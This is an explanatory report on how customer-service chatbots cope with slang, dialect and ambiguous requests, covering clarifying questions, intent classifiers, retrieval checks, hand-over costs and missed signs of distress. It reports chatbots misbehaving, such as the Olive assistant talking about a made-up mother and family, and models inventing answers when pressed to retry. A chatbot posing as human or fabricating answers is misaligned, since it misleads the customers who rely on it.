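Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, test when a model should ask for clarification, using a task based on shopping conversations. A customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The model gains 1 point for picking the right item, loses 1 for picking the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks. The same scoring can be applied to "run it back". If the chatbot's best reading has a probability *p* of being right, a guess scores 2*p* − 1 on average, while asking a question that settles the meaning scores 0.9. Their test has no refusals, but a refusal would reasonably score 0.

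| Chance that the best reading is right | Guess | Refuse | Ask one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.9 |

With these penalties, the chatbot should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If questions annoyed customers enough to warrant a penalty of 0.5 each, it should ask only when it is less than 75% sure. It should also ask only if the answer could change what happens next. If the shop uses the same form for refunds and replacements, the chatbot can send the form without asking.

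The calculation applies only when the customer can supply what is missing. She can explain what she meant by "run it back", but she cannot tell the chatbot how many black pairs are in stock in Leeds. A clarifying question therefore helps with unfamiliar words, but when a fact is missing, the chatbot needs to look it up or admit that it doesn't know.

In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's test conversations, most requests (1,701 of 2,483) were clear from the start, and another 550 needed just one clarifying question. The researchers trained a small additional component to choose between a proposed question and a proposed answer, and left the model that writes both unchanged. They report that this component chose the right number of questions more consistently than models trained in full by two common methods. Their simulated customer always answered truthfully, but a real one may ignore the question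 or leave.

A model also has to learn what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewarded a model separately for asking at the right time and for asking questions whose answers helped. Without either reward, the model asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous requests and 3.5% of clear ones. Removing only the timing reward roughly doubled the share of clarifying turns that failed. In some of these turns, the model asked a question and immediately answered it. In others, it only restated the request, as a chatbot does when it writes "You would like us to run it back" without asking the customer anything.

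*When and What to Ask* (2026) makes training conversations by removing information from complete requests. Because the researchers know what is missing, a second model can check whether the clarifying questions cover it. A shop could do something similar with old conversations in which an employee had to ask what a customer meant.

None of these experiments tested slang, whose meaning is often clear from the rest of the sentence, so the chatbot doesn't need to ask. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* searched Urban Dictionary entries for queer slang terms and found 3,184 sentences, 1,833 of which used the word in an unrelated sense. A chatbot that asked about every word with a slang meaning would needlessly question customers who meant "bear" or "tea" literally.

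If a sentence leaves two meanings open, a chatbot should ask which one the user means rather than just list both. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025), which examines how models define words such as "bluff", counts a reply as a request for clarification only if it asks the user for the context. For example, replying "'Run it back' can mean several things" does not count, but asking "Do you want another pair, or your money back?" does.

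## How a customer service system handles a message it cannot place

A customer who writes "these headphones are cooked, can you run it back" may reach one of two kinds of chatbot. One uses an intent classifier, which matches each message to an intent on a fixed list. The other uses retrieval and a language model. Many companies combine the two. Both designs can turn the customer away when the shop could have helped, or help her with something she did not ask for.

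### Scoring a fixed list of intents

The classifier gives every intent a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If intent *i* has the score *sᵢ*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = *e*^*sᵢ* / Σ *e*^*sⱼ*

The system picks the most probable intent if its probability is above the shop's threshold. Otherwise it sends the fallback reply. Suppose the threshold is 70% and two classifiers score the headphones message. Classifier B was trained on many messages in which "back" signalled a return, so it gives the refund intent a higher score. The scores are made up for illustration.

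| Intent | A: score | A: probability | B: score | B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return for a refund | 2.0 | 57.3% | 4.0 | 90.8% |
| Report a fault | 1.2 | 25.7% | 1.2 | 5.5% |
| Replace a product | 0.6 | 14.1% | 0.6 | 3.0% |
| Track an order | −1.0 | 2.9% | −1.0 | 0.6% |

With classifier A, the customer gets "Sorry, I didn't understand". This is a false fallback, because the shop does replace products. With classifier B, she gets a refund form, because B matches her message to the wrong request with high confidence. Lowering the threshold to 50% would not help A, because it would then send the refund form too. Raising it to 95% would stop B's mistake but would also reject many messages that B classifies correctly.

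A message that fits every intent on the list badly can still get a high probability for one of them, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 5, 0, 0 and 0 give the first intent a probability of 98%, and so do scores of −3, −8, −8 and −8.

Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, tested how rewording, though not slang, affects a classifier for flight enquiries. The classifier was right 97.9% of the time on the original wording, 97.4% with misspellings, 85.5% with abbreviations such as "2" for "to", and 76.8% with synonyms such as "reserve" for "book". The test had no out-of-scope category, so every error was a wrong match. When the researchers added paraphrases to the training examples, accuracy on synonyms rose to 91.8%. A shop could try adding old messages to its own training examples once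 its staff have worked out what they mean.

False fallbacks seem to be common in practice. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a German voice assistant on smartwatches, used mostly by people aged 60 to 90. About 6 to 7% of all requests ended in the fallback reply. The researchers sorted 3,030 different utterances that triggered it and found that 71% were background speech or accidental activations. Of the 892 that people meant for the assistant, 731 (82%) were requests for something it could do, and only 103 were clearly requests for something it could not.

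Some of these false fallbacks came from garbled words, as when the speech recognition program wrote "Pultmessen" for "Puls messen" (measure pulse) and the classifier could not place it. A typed chatbot has no microphone to trigger by accident, so its mix of fallbacks will differ. The labels are also the researchers' guesses at what users wanted, made from transcripts alone.

### Messages that fit no intent

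In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) measured how well classifiers recognise messages that should get the fallback reply. They paid online workers to write messages in the style of requests to an assistant. The resulting collection, CLINC150, has 22,500 messages for 150 intents and 1,200 that fit none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Out-of-scope messages were difficult to write, and when the researchers asked specifically for them, only about 69% of the messages they received were out of scope.

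They compared three ways of catching these messages: adding an extra "out of scope" intent with its own training examples, setting a threshold on the classifier's probability, and running a separate check before the classifier. The table gives the results for BERT, the model that placed supported messages most accurately. BERT is an early language model that Google released in 2018.

| Method | Supported messages placed correctly | Out-of-scope messages caught |
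|---|---|---|
| Extra intent, 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra intent, 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate check, with added Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

A classifier that is right 96 times out of 100 on supported messages may still match about half of the out-of-scope ones to some intent. Larson and colleagues consider this worse than a false fallback, because the user gets a completely wrong response rather than just a request to try again. For a shop, which error is worse depends on what happens next, because a customer who is repeatedly asked to try again may also leave.

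### Using a language model to place messages

A language model can do the classifier's job if its instructions list the intents and allow "none of these" as an answer. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, given no training examples, with a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. On CLINC150, Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope messages and RoBERTa caught 58.1%. But Claude placed 89.2% of the supported messages correctly, compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa. The published scores imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported messages and RoBERTa about ten.

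The language model also works better when the list of intents changes. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents in half and trained RoBERTa on one half. It scored 96.8% on those intents and 0% on the others, because it could not output labels it had not been trained on. Claude scored about 94% on both halves when given the relevant list each time. A shop that adds a trade-in offer could therefore describe it in the model's instructions. But Claude typically took about a second per message, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.

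Results on real customer conversations are much less encouraging. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) used data from Dialpad, which sells contact-centre software. They tested ordinary language models and "decision models", which only choose from a list of options and give each a probability. The table shows some of the results for 762 customer messages, 144 of which matched none of the offered intents.

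| Model | Type | Placed correctly when an intent fits | Recognised that none fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenJev | Decision model | 92.2% | 27.1% |
| JEV | Decision model | 92.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | Decision model | 83.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 90.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Language model | 89.8% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 86.4% | 84.7% |
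| Qwen 3.8 27B | Language model | 86.4% | 81.3% |

The models that were best at placing supported messages were often the worst at rejecting the rest. Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised only 29.2% of the messages that fitted no intent, whereas an older Claude model caught 85.6% in Rodrigues and Vas's test. The instructions and messages differed, so this does not show that the newer model is worse. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) found in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* that the ability to reject such messages depends heavily on how many intents there are and how broad they are. CLINC150 has also been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on it. A shop should therefore test a model on its own list of intents and its own customers' messages.

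A confidence threshold can also help with decision models, but it doesn't help equally with every kind of mistake. JEV classified 78.7% of the intent messages correctly, and 97.1% of those on which its confidence was at least 90%. In 12 of its 14 errors at that confidence level, it assigned an intent to a message that had none.

Developers can also pass only the doubtful messages to a language model. Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, built such a system around a classifier that was already handling tens of thousands of interactions a day:

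1. The classifier scores the intents.
2. A second program measures how poorly the message's vector can be rebuilt from those of the training examples. A poor fit means that the message is unusual.
3. If the fit is good, the system accepts the classifier's choice. If not, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B picks one of the classifier's top three intents or declares the message out of scope.

The researchers trained Llama without any real out-of-scope messages. They took ordinary messages, listed only wrong intents as options and made "out of scope" the correct answer. On their own customers' data, this raised the share of out-of-scope messages that Llama detected from 40.3% to 69.8% when it handled every message. However, about half of the messages it labeled out of scope were in scope. Sending it every message also gave slightly worse overall results than sending only the doubtful ones.

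This design works for the headphones message only if "Replace a product" is among the classifier's top three intents and the second program flags the message as unusual. The second program may not flag it, because the words are all common. The system would then send Classifier B's refund form without passing the message to Llama.

### Olive and the birthday scripts

An old script can produce a strange reply even when the system has placed the input correctly. In February 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its assistant, Olive, was talking about its mother on calls. In RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026), one user recalled that Olive asked for a date of birth and, after getting it, rambled about its mother, who was born in the same year. In Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged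 'mother' chats* (2026), a user quoted a similar reply about an uncle who was "one of the 1st ever fuel cells", after which Olive asked for a postcode.

Woolworths told the media that Olive's remarks about a family, which looked like a language model's invention, came from several replies about birthdays that a team member had written years earlier to make Olive more personable. The company said it had removed the replies after customer feedback. An analysis published by the University of Sydney (2026) concludes that anything resembling a birthdate probably triggered a "fun fact" from an old decision tree, a set of fixed rules that link inputs to replies.

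If the user's account is right, Olive had asked for the date and recognised it. A higher confidence threshold would not have stopped the reply, because a fixed rule either matches the input or does not. Better facts or a better language model would not have stopped it either. A company that adds a language model to an older chatbot therefore has to review the old scripts as well.

Olive also gave a wrong reply to a question that contained no slang. When the analyst asked what a particular product cost, Olive instead checked whether it was in stock and explained pickup fees.

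### Searching the shop's documents

In a retrieval system, the customer's message first goes to a search program, which can fail before the language model writes anything. A simple keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the message. Suppose the shop has these three passages and the search ignores common words such as "can" and "it".

| Passage | Shared words |
|---|---|
| "We replace headphones that stop working within two years." | headphones |
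| "To send headphones back for a refund, print a label." | headphones, back |
| "Headphones may get warm while charging." | headphones |

The customer needs the first passage, but the refund passage ranks highest. Most keyword searches also give more weight to rare words, so if "cooked" occurs only in the manual for a rice cooker, that manual may rank first.

Many systems instead turn the message and the passages into vectors and retrieve the passages whose vectors are closest to the message's. This can connect "cooked" with "stop working" if the model that produces the vectors has learned the slang sense. Otherwise, the passage about warm headphones may be closer. The search returns the closest passages even when none is close, unless the shop sets a minimum similarity.

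A language model can also restate the message before the search, for example as "headphones broken, customer wants a new pair". This helps if the model handles slang better than the search program does. If the model restates "run it back" as a request for a refund, the search will return documents about refunds, even though the customer wants a new pair. Looking the phrase up on the web first may help, as it did with new Korean words.

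The system must then detect when none of the retrieved documents is useful. Laskar and colleagues gave models a customer conversation and three help articles and asked which article, if any, answered the question. When none did, Qwen 3.8 27B recognised this in 76.7% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 73.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in only 27.8%, although it did better than the other two models when one of the articles was relevant.

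### When the documents do not contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls documents sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. If a customer asks how long the guarantee on refurbished headphones lasts, a page that gives only the guarantee for new headphones is relevant but insufficient. A page with an outdated figure for refurbished ones is sufficient, even though the answer is wrong, because the definition does not require knowing the correct answer. A program can therefore check sufficiency while the customer waits. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged it correctly in 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had labelled.

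Retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Answering more often helps when the documents contain the answer, but the models also often gave wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any documents at all may make models more confident. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

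Joren and colleagues advise against a general rule of blocking every reply for which the documents are insufficient. The models they tested answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly, often because they had learned the answer in training or could guess between two options. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency check with the model's stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold. Among the answers given, this raised the share that were correct by up to 10%, depending on the model and the questions.

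Their questions were mostly about general knowledge, though. A language model's training data may include who voiced Mickey Mouse, but it is very unlikely to include a small shop's guarantee for refurbished headphones. Blocking replies when the documents are insufficient is therefore more reasonable for questions about the shop's own rules.

A sufficiency check does not detect a misunderstanding either. Joren and colleagues count documents as sufficient for an ambiguous question if they answer each possible meaning. A page on the shop's site that explains both refunds and replacements could pass the check for "can you run it back", and the chatbot could still explain the wrong one.

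### Searching too much

A chatbot that finds nothing can search again, but more searching does not always help. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly on average, up from 55.5% without it. But they declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

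The decline comes mostly from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable questions fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 percentage points on average, although Kimi-K2 gained half a point. (The nine models' separate scores without search average 53.6%, slightly below the published 54.7%.) Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human judges 84% of the time, so differences of a few points are uncertain. The benefit of search for answerable questions is much clearer, since all nine models improved.

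Models did worst at abstaining when the question left out something necessary, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. They abstained on 27.7% of these questions without search and on 22.0% with it. "Can you run it back?" also leaves out something necessary. The chatbot cannot learn from the returns policy whether the customer wants a refund or a new pair, so it has to ask her.

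Xie and colleagues also measured the extra work, counting each token a model writes as 1 unit, each token it reads as 0.25 and each search as 500. A 300-token reply written after reading 4,000 tokens from two searches therefore takes 300 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,300 units. Search doubled the average work per correct reply, from 382 to 765 units. When OpenAI's o4-mini reasoned for longer, the work nearly tripled, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 74.1% to 74.6%.

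Models abstained more often when the search results included text indicating that the question had no answer. A shop whose customers keep asking about a scheme that does not exist can supply such text itself, with a help page that begins "We do not offer a trade-up guarantee."

### Checking the reply against its sources

The simplest check is whether the things a reply mentions exist. The help pages of Slack, a workplace messaging service, describe such a check for its assistant, Slackbot. If a reply links to a file or message that does not exist, Slack replaces the link with "Link not found". It replaces invented channels and people with "Channel not found" and "User not found". A shop could check product names, order numbers and offers against its database, which would catch an invented "Run It Back scheme".

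A false claim can appear next to a real link, so Slack advises users to review the whole reply if it contains a flag. A second program can compare each claim with the passage that should support it, which could catch a reply that wrongly extends the two-year guarantee to refurbished headphones. If the chatbot can carry out actions, the program can also compare the reply with the system's records. For example, a reply such as "I've ordered your replacement" should match an order in those records.

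Companies often use another language model for such checks, but a small, cheap one may do the job badly. Laskar and colleagues had models rate summaries and customer service conversations and compared the ratings with those of two stronger models. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance, the best model averaged 0.60. The decision models with 9 billion parameters or fewer scored between 0.06 and 0.19. The study did not compare the ratings with people's, so even 0.60 does not show how many errors a check would catch.

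Customers can also push a chatbot into guessing after it has correctly said it does not know the answer. Slack warns that if Slackbot says it does not know and the user tells it to try again without adding new information, it will probably start making things up. A customer service system could hand the conversation to a human agent when a customer repeats a question.

### When to hand over to an employee

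Whether to answer or hand over depends on what each outcome costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs the shop *w*, a hand-over costs *h* and a right answer costs nothing. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering is cheaper on average when

*w*(1 − *p*) < *h*

*p* > 1 − *h*/*w*

If a wrong answer costs 20 euros and a hand-over costs 4, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. At exactly 80%, answering costs an average of 4 euros, the same as a hand-over.

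This rule fails if the chatbot's confidence is wrong. Suppose it assigns 90% confidence to its replies to messages with slang but is right only 70% of the time. The estimated cost of answering is 20 × 0.1 = 2 euros, so it answers. The actual average cost is 20 × 0.3 = 6 euros, 2 euros more than a hand-over.

The shop might not notice this when it checks the chatbot's overall accuracy. Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 messages with 90% confidence, and 100 of them contain slang.

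| Messages | Right | Wrong | Cost of answering all | Cost of handing all over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 in standard wording | 830 | 70 | €1,400 | €3,600 |
| 100 with slang | 70 | 30 | €600 | €400 |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 100 | €2,000 | €4,000 |

The chatbot is right exactly 90% of the time overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated. But the shop would save 200 euros by handing over the messages with slang, if it could pick them out. To find this out, the shop has to check a sample of those messages separately.

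The best choice can also change during the day. If staff are busy and a hand-over costs 8 euros, the threshold drops to 60%, and answering the slang messages at 70% accuracy becomes cheaper than handing them over. A clarifying question may cost less than either option if the customer can supply what is missing.

Some mistakes are also worse than others. Schneider and colleagues consider it much riskier for their assistant to start the wrong action than to treat a supported request as unclear, which only adds one more turn for the user. A shop could likewise set a higher threshold for issuing a refund than for giving its opening hours.

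When the chatbot hands a conversation to an employee, it should include the customer's original words. The employee may understand "run it back" at once, while a summary such as "customer wants a refund" would repeat the chatbot's mistake.

### What people prefer after a misunderstanding

Fallback systems often send the same apology whatever went wrong. Schneider and colleagues argue that a system should match its reply to the cause by asking a question if the request is unclear, explaining its limits if it cannot do what the user wants, and staying silent if nobody was speaking to it. They tested how well programs could identify the cause, but not whether the new replies would satisfy users.

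Other researchers have asked people which replies they prefer. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which Ashktorab and colleagues compared preferences among eight ways for a chatbot to respond after a breakdown. *Oh, Sorry, I Think I Interrupted You* (2024) examined a robot that coaches people on their well-being. Participants described 12 mistakes the robot might make, including misunderstanding them, and could choose more than one suitable response to each.

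| Response | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Brief apology | 48 |
| Do nothing | 32 |
| Empathic response | 15 |
| Instructions on use | 10 |
| Technical explanation | 6 |

For small errors, participants mostly wanted the robot to move on. The study was small, and a refund request cannot continue after a misreading the way a coaching session can after an interruption. If the chatbot has sent the headphones customer a refund form, doing nothing leaves her with the wrong form. Customers may still prefer a brief correction, such as "Sorry, I misread that. Would you like a new pair instead?"

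Complaints about Olive also suggest that customers have little patience for a chatty assistant. In a post quoted by RNZ, one user said Olive's "fake banter" wasted time. According to the University of Sydney analysis, people generally respond well to warm, human-like chatbots but are more disappointed when one fails than when a plainly mechanical chatbot does.

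## Which users are misunderstood more often

A chatbot that handles slang or dialect badly gives worse service to the customers who use it most. The main cause is probably that most training text is in the standard form of a language. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers at about 33 million. Many of them write standard English at school and at work, so AAVE is probably much rarer in published text than in conversation.

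Teenagers' current slang is scarce in training data because much of it stays in private messages and some of it is newer than a model's training cutoff. Second-language writing is common online, but it varies with the writer's first language, so a particular unusual phrasing may still be rare.

Some indirect evidence suggests that dialect wording is less familiar to models. Lin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B's perplexity averaged 9.4 on tasks in standard English and 17.5 on the same tasks in AAVE.

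### The same task in standard English and AAVE

Lin and colleagues built a collection called ReDial from 1,216 tasks in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. They hired 13 AAVE speakers to rewrite the tasks in natural-sounding AAVE while keeping every number and condition. Other AAVE speakers checked the wording, and people who did not speak AAVE checked that no information was missing. In late 2024, the researchers gave both versions to 13 models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that some of these models solved.

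| Model | Standard English | AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9 | 48.0 |

The 13 models averaged 59.7% in standard English and 52.9% in AAVE. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B.

Planning tasks make up a fifth of the collection but account for about 9 of the 11.6 points that GPT-4o lost overall. These tasks ask how long a set of steps will take when some can happen at the same time. GPT-4o solved 78.3% of them in standard English and 31.2% in AAVE. When Lin and colleagues told it to reason step by step, the overall gap shrank to 4.3 points.

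The gap was also small for o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers. Many current chatbots do the same, so their gaps may be closer to o1-preview's than to GPT-4o's. But telling GPT-4 to reason step by step widened its gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points.

Unfamiliar wording does not seem to explain the whole gap. Lin and colleagues added errors to the standard English tasks until those tasks had higher perplexity than the AAVE tasks. The larger models tested this way still did worse on AAVE than on error-filled text with similar perplexity.

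Some of the difficulty came from phrases made of common words, similar to "run it back". For example, one AAVE version had "wrap it up" where the original had "encode the answer". When a prompt said "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name, GPT-4o also treated this as a general statement and missed the instruction to use that name.

However, "wrap it up" is also less exact than "encode the answer", and Lin and colleagues mention ambiguous comparisons in some of the mathematics tasks, so part of the gap may come from lost precision. Researchers could measure how much by having AAVE speakers solve the rewritten tasks.

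More recent research suggests dialect is still a problem for models, though perhaps a smaller one. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) write that models increasingly understand dialectal English but still reply in standard, US-leaning English. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) cites an earlier test of five less common English dialects on 12 datasets, in which models consistently did worse on the non-standard wording. Neither paper repeats the ReDial comparison on newer models, so the current size of the AAVE gap is uncertain.

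### When the style of a message changes the advice

A chatbot can understand two messages equally well and still answer them differently. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) studied this by changing the style or layout of patients' messages but keeping the medical facts. The study used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

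For each reply, the researchers recorded whether it told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get a further resource such as a test. Models vary their advice even when the message stays the same, so the researchers subtracted the variation they found when they resent the original. The table shows the remaining increases, in percentage points, for the advice on managing at home.

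| Change to the message | Advice changed | Switched to managing at home | Switched wrongly, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colorful" language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The last column covers only the cases for which clinicians' answers were available. "Colorful" messages, which imitate a patient who writes dramatically, had the largest effect on all three measures. Typing errors also often changed the advice, but the 1.0-point rise in switches to managing at home was not statistically significant. A customer who types carelessly may therefore get answers that vary more but aren't consistently worse.

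The "colorful" messages were also 10 to 15% longer than the originals. Llama 3 8B both wrote them and classified the models' replies, so its tendencies may have affected the results.

Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience with computers. This is weak evidence about second-language writers, who may also choose different words or order them differently.

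In a second experiment, the models had to diagnose 1,333 written cases, some of them through simulated conversations. Typing errors reduced their accuracy by about 7%, and extra spaces by 7 to 9%. Extra spaces do not change any words, so a lack of vocabulary cannot explain the drop they caused.

Clinicians may also respond to a patient's style, sometimes with good reason, since hesitant wording can signal doubt about a symptom. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compared models with clinicians. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes in gender and language style altered the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'.

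A shop could distinguish misunderstanding from unequal treatment by asking its model, in a separate conversation, to restate each message in standard English. If the model correctly restates "these headphones are cooked" as "these headphones are broken", but the chatbot offers a replacement to customers who write "broken" and only a repair guide to those who write "cooked", the problem is unequal treatment. Replies can also differ in tone. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which dialect speakers found chatbots' replies to dialect more negative than replies to standard English.

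### Young people's slang

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared how well four models, 24 young people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional content moderators understood 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, which the paper defines as people born between 2010 and 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about the expressions' basic meaning, how their meaning changes with context, and whether they could be harmful.

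| Group or model | Meaning | Context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 11 to 14 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| Parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 |
| Gemini | 62.4 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3 | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |

The models did about as well as the adults, and most did better on context. The models had more trouble recognising harm than explaining meanings. "Let him cook", for example, can be encouragement or mockery, and they missed the mockery. They also treated "is it acoustic" as neutral, although young people use it as a discriminatory insult.

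The gap between the young people and the models is probably exaggerated, because the young people saw screenshots from the platforms while the models got only the expression and a question about it. Mehta and Giunchiglia also marked the models' answers against interpretations that young people had approved. They did not test the same messages in standard wording, so their results do not show how much worse a chatbot serves a teenager who writes in slang.

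### Missed signs of distress

The most serious misunderstanding would be to take slang for suicide or self-harm literally. *VEILED-SH* (2026), a collection of indirect messages about self-harm, lists "sewer slide" for suicide and "barcode" for self-harm scars. "Barcode" is particularly easy to misread because it is an existing word used in a new sense. A chatbot could also make the opposite mistake and take figurative words about death literally.

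*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Clinicians wrote the scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers, using short messages and texting shorthand. When a teenager hinted at suicide, the chatbots failed to respond adequately in 52% of cases. Instructions that gave the user's age and told the chatbot to put safety first reduced failures across all the safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%, but did not improve responses to hints of suicide.

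The failure rate in single conversations was probably below 52%, because a chatbot was counted as failing a scenario if it failed any of several versions of it. A language model also judged the replies, and it agreed only moderately with clinicians.

In many of these failures, the chatbot seems to detect the hint but miss why it matters. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some chatbots write before they reply. When the teenager's first message contained a warning sign, this reasoning left out the sign in only 1% of cases, but in 30% it mentioned the sign without treating it as a risk.

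*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a simulated conversation in which a teenage girl's first message began "idk why im here". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both asked about suicidal intent in their first reply.

Companies can also run a separate filter that checks users' messages for signs of a crisis. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared three such filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of which described a crisis such as suicidal thoughts, abuse or psychosis. If 200 out of 10,000 messages described a crisis, the paper's results would imply roughly these numbers.

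| Filter | Crises caught, out of 200 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Verily | 198 | 76 |
| NVIDIA | 152 | 2,396 |
| OpenAI | 84 | 11 |

Most of the researchers work for Verily, which developed the best-performing filter. The other two filters are general-purpose and do not cover all the same kinds of crisis. On a different set of messages, chosen because they related to suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's filter detected 88.2% of the crises.

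Only 8.6% of the crisis messages in the first test contained slang or disguised language, such as "unalive" for killing oneself, so a filter could miss every one of these messages and still catch more than 91% of all the crisis messages. The tests show that chatbots and filters miss signs of distress, but not how often slang is the reason, because none of them compared the same message in plain wording and in slang.

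### What each remedy can lose

Developers can train models on more varied text. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, found that training on dialect made speech models more robust. They define robustness as the score on dialect divided by the score on standard language. This ratio can also rise because a model gets worse at standard language. If the dialect score stays at 60 while the standard-language score falls from 80 to 70, the ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.86, but dialect speakers gain nothing. Developers therefore need to check both scores.

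Large collections of dialect writing are hard to gather, and slang collected this year may be out of date by the time a model is in use. Training on dialect can also change how a chatbot writes. Painter and colleagues trained models on Australian, Indian and Northern British English, and some versions produced text that readers reliably recognised as dialect. Customers who write in dialect may not want a company's chatbot to imitate them.

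A cheaper remedy is to have the model rewrite each message in standard wording before answering. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* cites earlier work in which this improved the results of other language programs. Lin and colleagues tried it on ReDial by telling models to rephrase each task in standard English and then solve it. The models generally did better on AAVE, but still worse than on the standard English tasks without rephrasing. The replies also tended to be longer, so a company that pays by the token would pay more.

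Rewriting can also remove meaning. In AAVE, "they be cutting out" means that the headphones cut out regularly, which is lost if the model rewrites it as "they are cutting out," since that may describe a single occasion. If the model takes slang for self-harm literally when rewriting a message, a filter that checks only the rewritten version will miss the reference. The system should keep the original message and run any safety check on both versions.

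The chatbot can also ask the user what she meant. This avoids a wrong guess, but it makes more work for the users whose wording the model handles worst. If the chatbot asks about 5% of messages in standard English and 25% of those in dialect, dialect speakers have to explain themselves five times as often. A shop can check for this by comparing how often different groups of messages lead to a clarifying question or a hand-over.

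When a message may be a sign of danger, a question is worth that inconvenience, but chatbots often fail to ask one. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) sent five messages to each of six consumer chatbots. In each message, a child hinted at harm or distress, for instance while asking for help with homework. None of the 30 replies included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. The test was very small, and the messages were indirect rather than full of slang.

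In 6% of the cases that Mock and colleagues examined, a chatbot's reasoning identified a risk but skipped or delayed a step that the clinicians' criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused help. The judge marked the replies in 68% of these cases as failures.

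## What happened when deployed chatbots gave wrong answers

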